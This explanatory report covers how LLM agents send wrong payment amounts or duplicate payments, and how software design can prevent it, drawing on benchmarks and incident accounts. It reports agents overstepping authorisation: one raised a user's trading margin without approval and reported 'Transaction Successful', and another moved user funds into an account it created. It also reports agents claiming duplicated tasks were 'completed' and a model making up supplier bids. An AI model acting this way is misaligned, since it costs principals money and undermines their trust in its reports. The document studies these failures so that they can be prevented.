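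Newer models no longer tend to collapse in the first weeks. In February 2026 Futurism reported an average of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 and just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the later Opus 4.8 as a step back in performance. Claude Opus 5 then set a record average of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). TechRepublic calls the simulation "competitive", so this score may come from a related test, Vending-Bench Arena, and may not be comparable with the earlier ones.

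Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, nearly six times the record. But a final balance does not measure how often an agent misread its account. It also depends on pricing, negotiation and honesty, and TechRepublic notes that Opus 5 made up supplier bids. The higher scores still suggest that newer models keep better track of orders and stock, because an agent that repeatedly assumed late deliveries had arrived would struggle to trade for a year.

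### Keeping the balance in a program variable

Most agents keep numbers as text and copy them from one step to the next. *CaveAgent* (Ran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) stores them as variables in a Python program that keeps running between messages. The model writes code that subtracts a payment from a variable called "balance", and Python does the arithmetic and stores the result. Later code can refer to the variable by name, so the model doesn't have to copy the figure.

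The bank-account test consists of 40 instructions across two conversations. In one, a customer called Carol starts with a balance of 500 and a loan of 2,000 at 8%. The agent adds interest of 160, which brings the loan to 2,160. Her pay of 800 raises the balance to 1,300. The next instruction is to pay off the smaller of 15% of the balance and 15% of the loan. Those are 195 and 324, so the agent should pay 195, leaving a balance of 1,105 and a loan of 1,965. Every later instruction builds on these figures, so one early mistake can make the later results wrong.

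DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Pro got all 40 steps right. Qwen3-Coder, a much smaller model, got 85%. The researchers did not run this test with ordinary tool calls, so these scores alone don't show how much the variables helped.

A separate, more informative comparison covers tasks in finance, online shopping and connected devices, and includes a third kind of agent, which saves its data in files.

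| Model | Success with program variables | Success with ordinary tool calls | Success with files |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 94.6% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 88% | 96% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83% | 48% | 62% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance. Still, all three models did better with variables than with ordinary tool calls, and the weakest model gained most. For Gemini 3 Pro, files worked as well as variables, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from keeping the data outside the conversation.

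Compaction cannot shorten or reword a balance stored in a variable, but the balance can still go out of date. In the bank-account test, the variable stayed current because it was the account itself, and only the agent's own code changed it. With a real bank, the variable would hold a copy of the bank's figure, and a deposit or charge would make that copy out of date, just as it would a balance recorded in text. A crash could also erase the variable. Ran and colleagues say that their software can save its variables and reload them in a later session, but this restores the balance as it was when saved, even if the account has changed since.

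## How does a correct balance lead to a wrong amount?

An agent with an up-to-date balance can still send the wrong amount if it mistakes the balance for another figure, such as the amount a purchase added, or mishandles it when preparing a payment request. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which classifies agents' errors, lists misread tool results separately from mistakes in arithmetic, rounding and units. These errors need different remedies because a calculator can prevent arithmetic mistakes but doesn't help an agent that enters the wrong figure.

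### Mistaking the total for the increment

The total is everything an account holds, and the increment is what one transaction added or removed. If the balance is B₀ before a purchase and B₁ after it, then:

amount bought = B₁ − B₀

Suppose a wallet holds 52,380,000 tokens (B₀) and the agent buys 60,000 more to give away. The balance is now 52,440,000 (B₁), and subtracting B₀ gives 60,000. An agent that mistakes B₁ for the amount it bought sends 52,440,000 tokens, 874 times the intended amount, and empties the wallet. These figures are illustrative, but pashpashpash describes the same mistake in the Lobstar Wilde transfer. A balance check before the purchase would have given the Lobstar Wilde agent B₀, but it would still have had to subtract B₀ from B₁.

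The size of the error depends on what the wallet already held:

amount sent ÷ amount bought = B₁ ÷ (B₁ − B₀) = 1 + B₀ ÷ (amount bought)

If the wallet was empty before the purchase, the balance equals the amount bought, and the agent sends the right amount by luck. A developer who always tests with an empty wallet would never see the fault. If the wallet already held as much as the agent bought, the agent sends double. The payment network won't catch the error, however large, because an account always has enough to send its full balance.

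The subtraction is reliable only if nothing else enters or leaves the wallet between the two readings. If a stranger sends 5,000 tokens in the meantime, B₁ − B₀ comes to 65,000 and the agent gives away the stranger's tokens too. The agent can avoid this problem by taking the number of tokens bought from a purchase receipt that states it.

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat a target balance as the amount to add. If a principal says "Top up the travel card to 100 dollars" and the card holds 70, the agent should send 30. If it sends 100 instead, the card ends up with 170.

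### Money that the account holds but cannot spend

The available balance is the total minus pending payments and reserved sums. Suppose an account holds $1,000, but a card payment of $300 has not settled and the principal has set aside $200 for tax. The available balance is $500. If the principal asks the agent to pay as much as it can of a $900 invoice, an agent that uses the total sends $900, which is $400 too much. The bank may reject that transfer because of the pending card payment. But it has no reason to reject a transfer of $700, because it does not know about the tax money.

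Accounts used for trading can be more confusing. In October 2025, the company Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, in which six models each traded with $10,000 of real money. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek v3.1. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on the price of a cryptocurrency without owning it. The trader puts up collateral and can take a position many times larger. Every two or three minutes, software sent each model market and account data, and the model decided whether to trade and how much.

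Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reproduces some of what Claude received. At one point the text gave these figures:

| Label in the text | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Available cash | $4,304.62 | Money free for new trades |
| Current account value | $12,295.93 | Cash, collateral behind open trades, and profit not yet taken |
| Value of the Bitcoin position | $68,731.65 | The Bitcoin that the contract covers, most of it not backed by Claude's own money |

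All three figures are correct, but only the first is the money Claude could use for a new trade. Using the account value would overstate it almost threefold, and using the position value sixteenfold.

In trials before the contest, Nof1 used "free collateral" and "available cash" interchangeably. The models sometimes made the right assumption and sometimes failed to decide. The problem stopped after Nof1 defined the terms. Nof1 considers the ambiguity understandable but says a reliable agent should make a clear assumption and carry on. That advice is riskier for payments, because a wrong guess can send money that can't be recovered.

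### Ceilings taken for targets

An agent can also misread an instruction about how much of its balance to use. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 21-day market in which 3,505 agents traded their users' ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. In tests beforehand, agents treated the instruction "allocate up to 33%" as a target rather than a ceiling. An agent with 3 ETH could have put any amount up to 0.99 ETH into a token, but it aimed for 0.99. Some agents kept trading back towards that share as prices changed, and each trade cost 2.3% in fees.

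The team had a similar problem when it set minimum rates for how often agents should watch without trading. Agents on the most active setting traded in 8.3% of their turns, less often than agents on the middle setting, who traded in 10.7%. The team restored the intended order by replacing the percentages with comparative descriptions of the settings.

An agent would make the same kind of mistake in a purchase if it offered a supplier $50 because its principal said "pay no more than $50", when the supplier would have accepted $35.

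### Base units and display units

People usually write amounts in display units, such as dollars or whole tokens. To convert them:

base units = display amount × 10^(number of decimals)

With USDC's six decimals, 20 USDC is 20,000,000 base units. Mistakes in this conversion are usually off by a power of ten.

| What the model does | Base units requested | USDC requested |
|---|---|---|
| Converts correctly | 20,000,000 | 20 |
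| Enters the display amount in a base-unit field | 20 | 0.00002 |
| Uses two decimals, as for dollars and cents | 2,000 | 0.002 |
| Uses nine decimals, as for SOL | 20,000,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Enters base units in a display-unit field | 20,000,000,000,000 | 20,000,000 |

An account with 150 USDC cannot cover the last two payments, so the network rejects them. It accepts the two tiny ones, and the recipient gets almost nothing. A small balance therefore gives some protection against overpaying because of a unit error. The decimal theory of the Lobstar Wilde transfer can be true only if the wallet held enough to cover a thousandfold mistake.

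*Intent2Tx* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 16 models could turn ordinary requests into Ethereum transactions. One request was to transfer 4.399312393802940721 LPT, a token with 18 decimals, so the correct amount in base units was 4399312393802940721. The answer format required ETH amounts in display units but most token amounts in base units. The correct answer for one swap therefore included both 0.0534 ETH and a 28-digit token amount. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model, wrote decimals in fields that accept only whole numbers. Software cannot encode such a transaction, so this mistake would stop the payment before any money moved.

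The same swap shows how a wrong power of ten can slip through. The request sets a minimum of 153.71 million tokens, but the minimum in the reference answer is about 1,537 million if the token has the usual 18 decimals. Pan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the requests from records of real transactions, so the model probably misplaced the decimal point. The minimum makes a swap fail if the market returns too few tokens, so a minimum ten times too low would allow the swap even at a terrible price.

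*EVM-QuestBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on writing code for blockchain transactions and lists unit conversion among the common causes of failure. The checking software converted the requested amount into base units and compared it with the actual change in the account. For transfers, it allowed a difference of 0.1%, so it accepted rounding errors but caught any amount that was off by a power of ten. The overall scores combine unit errors with other errors, so they don't show how often models got the units wrong.

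Similar mistakes occur outside finance. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), agents tried to solve a spacecraft-trajectory problem and mixed kilometres with metres and days with seconds. Often the problem statement and a software library used different units, and the agent did not convert between them.

Percentages can also be entered in the wrong unit. Barton and colleagues' software stored the maximum trade size in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. A cap of 5% is 500 basis points, so someone who entered 5 to mean 5% would set a cap of 0.05%, a hundred times too low.

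### Converting at a moving price

If a principal sets a payment in dollars and the agent pays in another asset, the quantity to send is:

quantity = dollar value ÷ price per unit

At $80 per SOL, $320 is 4 SOL. If the price rises to $84 before the agent pays, 4 SOL is worth $336, which is 5% too much. The error can be larger for tokens that few people trade. The published valuations of Lobstar Wilde's transfer imply that LOBSTAR rose by about 75% after the story spread.

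A conversion mistake makes the amount far more wrong than an old price does. An agent that loses track of which asset the amount is in and sends 320 SOL has sent 80 times too much. An agent that multiplies by the price instead of dividing requests 25,600 SOL, 6,400 times too much.

An agent can also take the wrong price from a correct list. Nof1's early prompts listed market data from newest to oldest. Although the prompts stated this order, several models read the data backwards and drew the wrong conclusion about the market. In a later prompt, ten Bitcoin prices ran from 107,726.5 to 107,982.5, oldest first. Reading them backwards would give a current price only 0.24% too low, but it would turn a rise into a fall. The same mistake with a bank statement could produce a much larger error. If the balances are 20, 120 and 150, newest first, an agent that reads them backwards believes it holds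 150 when it holds 20.

The explicit note had not been enough, so Nof1 fixed the immediate error by listing the oldest data first, the order in which the models were already reading it. However, Nof1 gives no error counts, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may not need this change.

These models could convert amounts correctly. In one trade, Claude planned to put up 40% of its $8,308.94 in available cash, or about $3,323, as collateral. The position would be twenty times as large, or about $66,500 of Bitcoin. At a price of $107,982.50, that is 0.615 Bitcoin, which Claude rounded to 0.62 in its order.

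A smaller model, Qwen 3 30B-A3B, entered a trade at 4,463.7 and wrote that it would take its profit at "+0.5% (4,477.47)". A 0.5% gain would be about 4,486, so the percentage and the price conflicted. The model later detected the conflict, hesitated and held its position instead of taking the profit. It may have calculated the target from a slightly lower price quoted before the trade went through, but Nof1 does not say. Clearer account data would not necessarily have helped, because the conflict was in the model's own plan.

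How numbers were presented also mattered in *Agent Trading Arena* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2025), a simulated stock market for agents. Models reasoned poorly about plain-text figures and relied too much on recent values, but did better with charts. Charts help with spotting trends, but an agent still needs the exact figure to make a payment.

### Copying and calculating long numbers

A model writes numbers the same way it writes other text, one token after another, so it can drop or repeat a digit. Leaving a zero off 52,000,000 makes the amount ten times too small, while changing a digit near the end may make almost no difference.

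Punctuation can also change an amount. In Germany, "1.250" usually means one thousand two hundred and fifty, but an American reader would take it as one and a quarter. An agent that reads it the American way on a German invoice underpays by a factor of 1,000. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) distinguishes bad arithmetic from formatting errors, in which a model calculates the right value but writes it in the wrong notation. If the payment software then reads that notation differently, the amount will be wrong.

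An agent can also make mistakes when it copies a list of payments. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes how models that copy long lists of values into a program can omit some and duplicate others, while the program still runs without an error. Suppose an agent copies 200 salaries, leaves out one of $3,000 and repeats another of the same amount. The number of payments and the total are both correct, but one employee gets paid twice and another gets nothing.

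In a much milder example from Pan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 was told to send 15,107,747.49 SPELL tokens and dropped the 0.49, an error of about three parts in a hundred million. Even a perfect reading of the request would have failed their strict score, because the reference answer had 16 more decimal digits than the request. Low scores on that measure therefore don't mean that models nearly always send a seriously wrong amount.

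For a better measure, the researchers in the same study ran the transactions on a copy of the blockchain and accepted balance changes within 1% of the reference. When they gave GPT-5.2 similar transactions as examples, its transactions ran in 74.4% of tests and produced the right changes in 69.7%, so in nearly 5% of tests a transaction went through but had the wrong effect. Some of these errors may have been in the recipient or operation rather than the amount.

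Agents do not reliably notice such errors afterwards. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) replaced one value in an agent's first tool call with a wrong value in a valid format. This turned a correct result into a wrong one in 286 paired runs, and in 157 of them the agent never repeated the call with the right value. The experiment concerned tool calls in general, but it shows that checking the format of an amount is not enough. Even if an agent noticed a wrong payment, it would often be too late to correct it.

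### Better amount fields and balance outputs

Developers can prevent many of these mistakes by leaving less for the model to interpret or calculate. A request that contains only "20" could mean 20 dollars, 20 SOL or 20 base units. A safer payment tool requires the amount, the asset and the unit, for example "20", "USDC" and "whole tokens". The tool then looks up the token's decimals and converts the amount to 20,000,000 base units. It should reject an amount such as 20.1234567 USDC, which has more decimal places than USDC allows, instead of silently rounding it.

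The software should then keep the result as a whole number. The usual computer format for decimal numbers may round whole numbers above 2^53, or about 9 × 10^15. For a token with 18 decimals, that many base units equal only 0.009 of a token. Programmers can avoid this rounding by using a whole-number type without this limit or storing the digits as text.

The model should not have to supply the number of decimals. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of research on agent failures, cites an experiment in which models tended to invent plausible values for missing details when they should have asked the user. A model that doesn't know a token's decimals might likewise enter 18 because 18 is common on Ethereum.

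Code can also handle price conversions and subtraction. If the principal wants to send $320 in SOL, the model can submit "320 US dollars, paid in SOL", and the software can fetch the current price and calculate the quantity. After a purchase, the software can return the figures with labels:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Held before this purchase | 52,380,000 LOBSTAR |
| Bought in this purchase | 60,000 LOBSTAR |
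| Held after this purchase | 52,440,000 LOBSTAR |
| Available to send | 52,440,000 LOBSTAR |

A response containing only "52,440,000" would be just as accurate, but the model would have to work out what the figure meant. A still safer design lets the agent give a purchase's receipt number and ask to send whatever that purchase bought. The software supplies the 60,000, so the model never has to copy it, although the agent can still choose the wrong receipt.

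The position of a label or warning affects whether a model uses it. When Barton and colleagues moved a sentence about trading fees from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first, the share of sampled explanations that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. Developers should put the available balance and its definition next to each other, just before the model chooses an amount. However, agents that read about the fees first often became reluctant to trade at all.

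Finally, a blank amount should produce an error. If the tool treats a blank as "send everything", an agent that leaves out the amount will empty the account. A principal who wants to close an account can use a separate command to empty it. The error would not stop an agent that enters its whole balance as an ordinary amount, as Lobstar Wilde may have done.

Barton and colleagues offer some evidence that such changes help. In their internal test of token swaps, Claude 4 produced correct transactions 87% of the time in May 2025, and Claude 4.6 did so 96% of the time in March 2026. Adding more structured requests, automatic checks, retry rules and other controls raised the 96% to 99.9%. The team was testing its own system, and because it changed several things at once, the result does not show how much the clearer amount fields contributed.

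## What goes wrong when a payment fails or its outcome is unknown?

An agent that chooses the right amount can still cause an unintended transfer if its payment request returns an error or gets no reply. It may pay twice, leave a bill unpaid, or change the payment until it goes through.

### A payment with no reply

Suppose an agent asks a payment service to send a designer 20 USDC.

1. The software sends the request and waits 30 seconds for a reply.
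2. No reply comes, so the software stops waiting and adds "Error: request timed out" to the conversation.
3. The model has to choose what to do next from that text.

The same error message can appear in three different cases. The request may never have reached the service, so the designer has not been paid. The service may have paid the designer, but its reply was lost. Or the request may still be in a queue, and the payment will go through in a minute or an hour.

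This table shows how much the designer ends up with, in USDC:

| What the agent does next | Request never arrived | Paid, but the reply went missing | Still in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Sends the payment again | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Checks the payment history and sends again if it finds nothing | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Sends it again with the original idempotency key | 20 | 20 | 20 |
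| Sends it again with a new idempotency key | 20 | 40 | 40 |

If the agent gives up, the principal may still owe the designer 20 USDC and not know it. If the agent retries, the account may pay 40 USDC in total. An account with 150 USDC can cover both payments, so nothing blocks the second one.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a test of how models respond to timeouts, treats a retry as justified only if there is proof that the first attempt ended without effect and cannot take effect later, or if the service guarantees that a repeat will not pay again. By this standard, an agent that retries without either has made a mistake, even if the designer happens to receive exactly 20.

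### How an idempotency key works

An idempotency key is an identifier sent with a payment so that the service carries out a repeated request only once. A request might be repeated, for example, when the service pays but its reply is lost.

Without a key, the agent sends 20 USDC and the balance falls from 150 to 130. The agent sees a timeout and repeats the request. The service can't distinguish the repeat from a payment for a second bill of the same amount, so it pays again and the balance falls to 110.

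With a key, the first request carries the label "invoice-1042". The service pays and stores the label with the receipt. When the repeat arrives with the same label, the service finds the stored receipt and returns it without paying again, so the balance stays at 130.

If the agent gives its retry a new key, such as "invoice-1042-retry1", the service finds no match and pays again. Using a new key for every attempt gives no more protection than using no key. This is a common programming mistake. In *Idempotency Issue Causing Duplicate Payment Attempts Through the Square Payments API Integration*, a thread on a payment company's developer forum, one respondent says a second payment almost certainly means that the key changed, and advises creating the key once per checkout, before the first attempt, and storing it.

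LLM agents make this mistake more likely. A conventional program resends the request it saved, but a model writes a new tool call after reading the error, and it may reword the payment note or round a number differently. *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (2026) points out that software calculating the key from the request's text will then produce a different key.

Calculating the key from only the recipient and amount creates the opposite problem. If the principal owes the designer 20 USDC for each of two logos, the second payment gets the same key as the first, so the service returns the old receipt and the designer is 20 USDC short. It is safer to tie the key to the invoice and store it outside the model.

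Keys also expire. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, recognises a repeated key for 24 hours by default. An agent that retries two days later could pay again, even with the original key.

### Keys in tests with LLM agents

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated a subscription renewal and a wire transfer in which the service completed the payment but the confirmation never arrived. When the software simply retried after errors, it duplicated 60% of the renewals and 35% of the wire transfers. With idempotency keys, it duplicated none. The agents ran on two small Llama models, and the benchmark set the retry method, so these results reflect the method more than the models' judgement.

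The same team tested two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, on 12 tasks, most of them unrelated to payments. Attaching keys to every request helped only modestly because most of the simulated services ignored them. The agents recovered correctly in 33% of the tasks they could complete without a fault. When every service supported keys, this rose to 97%, with no duplicates.

Some payment standards leave that protection optional. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that one checkout protocol requires a key in its ordinary web interface but not in its version for agents' tools. An agent can complete a valid checkout without a key, and repeating that request can repeat both the payment and the order.

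Models can also pick the wrong key. Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna the correct key for a timed-out request, the rules for using it, and an unrelated key. When they labelled the unrelated key "Alternative key string", Luna retried with the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions. When they labelled it "Candidate recovery key", Luna retried with the correct key in only 10 of 40, used the wrong key in 11, and left the task unresolved in 19. Two related models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. The tasks involved software projects, and the label was deliberately misleading, but ordinary software can attach the stored key, so there is little reason to let a model choose one.

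### When checking first is not enough

If the service does not accept keys, the agent can look for the payment before retrying. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes software that does this after every unclear reply. It retries only if the records show that the action did not take effect, and does not retry if they are inconclusive. In a task that recorded invoices, at the highest fault rate tested, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 76% to 20%. However, the researchers had instructed the comparison agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys, so a more sensible agent would have gained less.

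The remaining risk is a payment that is still in progress. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured this in 25,930 runs with nine recent models and six simulated services. Six of the models, which Li classes as frontier models, nearly always checked before retrying. They duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs when it had succeeded and only the reply was missing, but in 56% when the first request was still in progress. When the network delivered one request twice and the agent saw an ordinary success message, the rate was 74%, and only a key sent with the original request could have prevented the duplication.

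Most of the duplicates were posts, emails and software deployments, so these rates don't measure double payment. The simulated card charges accepted keys, which the frontier models usually attached without being told to, and those models duplicated only 1.5% of actions that accepted a key. The high rates suggest a risk of double payment with tools that don't accept keys. Duplicates may be more common in ordinary use, because every task in the test ended with an instruction to do each thing exactly once. In a comparison of six models, removing that instruction raised the duplicate rate from 58% to 71% when the first request was still in progress.

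Li also proves that checking the payment history isn't enough to prevent double payment. Suppose an agent always gets a bill paid within a time T, by retrying if the history doesn't show the payment. Let λ be the delay before a completed payment appears in the history. If the first request goes through later than T + λ, then until the agent retries, it sees the same thing as if the request had been lost. It pays again, and then the first payment also goes through.

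The agent can avoid this only if it knows Δ, the longest time a request can take, and waits Δ + λ before checking. In Li's tests with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited at least 120 seconds before checking got 99% of runs right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited an hour got 84% right, and an average run took about 50 minutes. With keys available for every action, agents got 92% right in under a minute.

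Some blockchains provide such a time limit. An ordinary Solana transaction expires, normally within a minute or two, if the network has not processed it. The agent can then check the ledger and safely build a new one. Resubmitting the identical signed transaction is also safe, because the network accepts it only once. But if a tool signs a new transaction while the old one can still go through, the agent could pay twice.

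The frontier models in Li's study made more duplicates when they could consult an up-to-date record (28%) than when they had no way to check (13%). They trusted an empty result from the record, which could not show requests still in progress. When they had no record, they usually asked a human operator.

Automatic retries by software libraries are even worse. Some libraries repeat a timed-out request before the model learns of the error. In Li's tests, these retries cut the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. Developers should turn them off for any payment that has no key.

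### Changing the payment to get past an error

When a payment fails with a clear error, the agent knows why, and it may be tempted to change something the principal had set if that could make the next attempt succeed.

The most detailed example comes from *Silent Override* (2026), a blog post by Cobo, a company that sells cryptocurrency wallets. According to the post, on 26 March 2026 a user asked an agent to open a Bitcoin perpetual future on Drift, a trading platform on Solana. The position would gain if Bitcoin rose, and was to be ten times as large as the margin (the collateral).

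| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:58 | The user requests the trade. The agent later estimates that it needs about 0.07 SOL. |
| 11:49 | The user tells the agent to use 0.1 SOL as margin. |
| 11:51 | Drift rejects the order for insufficient collateral. The agent raises the margin to 0.2 SOL, completes the trade and reports "Transaction Successful". |
| 11:58 | The user checks the wallet and finds 0.1 SOL less than expected. |

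At about $83.20 per SOL, the authorised margin was worth $8.32, but Drift required $8.52, which was $0.20 or about 0.0024 SOL more. The agent added 0.1 SOL, roughly 42 times the shortfall. When the user questioned it, the agent acknowledged that it should have asked permission to raise the margin to just over 0.11 SOL.

This account comes from Cobo, which sells an agent wallet and uses the story to argue for it. Cobo says that an agent using its wallet can only stop and report when it meets an obstacle. In the post, Cobo does not name the agent, model or wallet involved or identify the transaction, so outsiders can't confirm the story on Solana's ledger. Cobo also does not say whether the position doubled along with the margin. If the position stayed the same size, the extra 0.1 SOL was still the user's collateral, though now exposed to losses on the trade.

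Cobo blames training that rewards models for completing tasks. That is plausible, but the post offers no supporting transcript or experiment. The agent might also have treated 0.1 SOL as an estimate, since it had suggested 0.07 earlier.

The post describes a second case, on the prediction market Polymarket. An agent wrongly concluded that the user's wallet could not produce the signature it needed. It created a temporary account, moved the user's money into it and made the purchase from there. It then reported success, although the assets were at an address the user did not control. Cobo again gives no evidence a reader could check.

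An idempotency key might not have prevented either transfer, because it stops repeats of the same payment, and these agents made a different payment after the first attempt failed.

### False reports of success

In the Drift case, the agent reported "Transaction Successful" for a trade that went through but differed from the user's instruction. If Cobo's account is right, the agent's own record included the change, but its message to the user didn't mention it.

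After a duplicate payment, the agent may not have the information to report it. Li found 1,279 runs in the main experiment with at least one duplicate. In 90% of them the agent reported the task as "completed", and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain, although the report form had a field for this. Some of the duplicates happened after the agent had finished, when a delayed request went through. A principal therefore can't rely on the closing message and needs to compare the agent's record with the account's own, which is called reconciliation.

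### Keeping a record of payment states

Much of the confusion comes from software that treats every payment as either a success or a failure. A more useful record has four states, and ordinary software keeps it outside the model.

| State | Evidence for it | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The recipient, amount and key are on record, and no request has gone out | Send the payment or cancel it |
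| Sent | The request may have left | Query its status, or repeat it with the same key |
| Settled | The service or network has confirmed the payment | Nothing more for this bill |
| Failed | The service has confirmed that it did not pay and will not do so later | Make a new attempt within the original instructions, or ask the principal |

A payment that times out stays in the "sent" state until a definite answer from the service moves it to "settled" or "failed". An empty payment history is not enough to mark it "failed" if the request could still be in progress.

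The software should record a payment as "sent" just before it sends the request. If it records this afterwards, a crash between the two steps leaves the payment marked "proposed", and a new session may pay it again. If it records first, the worst result of a crash is a status query about a request that was never sent.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to whole tasks. The software keeps a log that shows, after a crash, which actions are complete, cancelled, pending or reversed. It also holds back actions that affect the outside world until it has checked the task as a whole.

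### Reversing payments and holding them back

If one step of a task fails, the software can sometimes undo the earlier ones. Programmers call this a compensating action. For example, if an agent books a hotel and then can't get a flight, it can cancel the hotel.

*Atomix*, a system by Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), sorts actions by whether they can be undone. It makes refundable bookings immediately and cancels them if the task fails. It holds transfers and emails until the rest of the task is ready, and reports them to the agent as queued.

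The researchers tested this on simulated retail tasks with GPT-4.1, now an old model, and gave each tool call a 30% chance of a fault. *Atomix* completed 57% of 30 tasks without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes. Six alternatives completed between 0% and 7%. A seventh, which resumes from the agent's saved progress, reached 53%, too close to *Atomix* to tell them apart in a test of this size. In a separate email test, *Atomix* blocked all 500 emails that should not go out and released all 500 valid ones.

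Holding a transfer back prevents the agent from paying for a plan that later fails. But the request can still time out once the software releases the transfer, so the request also needs a key. The protection also depends on developers labelling each action correctly. If a developer mislabels a blockchain transfer as refundable, the software will send it at once and have no way to get the money back.

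Trying to reverse a payment can cause new problems. A hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and a price may change before the agent can reverse a trade. An agent that tries to refund a double charge can also refund the wrong charge, or both. Li counts a refunded duplicate as an error, because the customer had still paid twice until the refund. The law determines whether a principal can demand a duplicate payment back from an unwilling recipient.

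### Errors that return control to the principal

When the Drift trade couldn't go through as approved, the agent should have lost its permission to continue. Cobo proposes locking the fields that a user has approved, so that the agent can read the amount and recipient but not change them. If the payment can't go through with those details, the software stops and prompts the user. For the Drift trade, a useful error message would have given the approved margin of 0.1 SOL, the required $8.52 and the shortfall of $0.20. The software would then have waited for the user to approve a new amount.

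Fees and prices change between approval and payment, so an agent under strict locking must ask about every extra cent and may miss the trade or annoy the principal. The principal can reduce this problem by approving a range, such as "use 0.1 SOL, or up to 0.11 if the platform requires it". That would have covered the Drift shortfall without allowing the agent to double the margin.

For timeouts, the message should state that the outcome is unknown and name the permitted next steps. Its wording affects what the model does. Li tested software that verified an action before allowing an identical retry and notified the agent of this check. In runs where the first request was still in progress, one model, GPT-6 Sol, asked a human 12% of the time without the notice and 3% with it. Its duplicate rate in those runs rose from 50% to 71%, because the software's check could not detect the pending request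 either.

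## How often do agents make these errors?

The tests and field reports that come closest to giving an error rate for payments measure whether an agent completed a customer's request, broke a rule, reported a wrong number or made a profit. They don't report what share of agents' payments were unintended.

Pan and colleagues' blockchain study comes closest, of the tests already described, to measuring how often agents make these errors. In nearly 5% of its tests, GPT-5.2 completed a transaction that had the wrong effect. The requests were more complicated than paying a bill, so this rate may not apply to ordinary payments.

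### Refunds and charges in simulated customer service

τ-bench is a set of simulated customer-service tasks. In its airline version, an agent talks to a simulated customer and can book flights, change them and issue refunds. Software then compares the final booking database with the correct one. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models on 26 of the 50 airline tasks. They left out the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

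Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across the 15 models. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the record of each run for broken rules. An agent broke the rule on amounts if, for example, it charged the wrong sum, gave a discount of the wrong value or refunded more than the customer had paid. Other rules covered privacy, identity checks, unauthorised changes and customers who talk an agent into ignoring company policy.

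The Princeton team publishes scores for each model alongside its *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The figures below come from its pages for *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5*.

| Model | Released | Runs with the correct final result | Runs that broke at least one rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 6.4% |

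The last column covers every rule, so GPT-4o found a wrong amount in at most 6.4% of GPT-5.5's runs. This is a rate per conversation, and a conversation can include several payments or none. GPT-4o may also have missed some errors. Its instructions did not list a refund that was too small as an example of a wrong amount.

All these percentages fit a total of 78 runs, or three per task, although the paper describes five per task. If there were 78 runs, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in five and GPT-5.2 in four, a difference too small to mean anything. Both did far better than Claude 3 Haiku. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 19 percentage points, but there was no sign that violations fell.

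Running each task several times also shows how far a user can rely on a success. The researchers score each task's consistency as:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded, so a task scores 1 if every run had the same outcome and 0 if half succeeded. With three runs, a mixed result scores 1/9. GPT-5.5's average of 0.829 therefore means that five of the 26 tasks had mixed results. Given its overall accuracy, it must have succeeded all three times on 18 or 19 tasks (about 70%). GPT-5.2 did so on 12 or 13 (about half).

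Wrong amounts probably account for a minority of failures in such simulations. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts these tasks to Southeast Asian languages, includes 150 airline runs in English with GPT-5 mini. Another model judged that the agent had made a critical error in 81 of them. Only five critical errors involved a wrong value in a tool call, so at most 3.3% of runs had this kind of error, and the value could have been a date or a flight number. But the judge may have put some wrong amounts under another label, which this count would miss.

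An agent can also be marked as failing because the answer key is wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer who cancelled two reservations and asked for the total cost of the other two, which cost $402 and $306. The agent made all the right changes and correctly reported $708, but the official result was a failure because the answer key required $1,628, which included the cancelled reservations.

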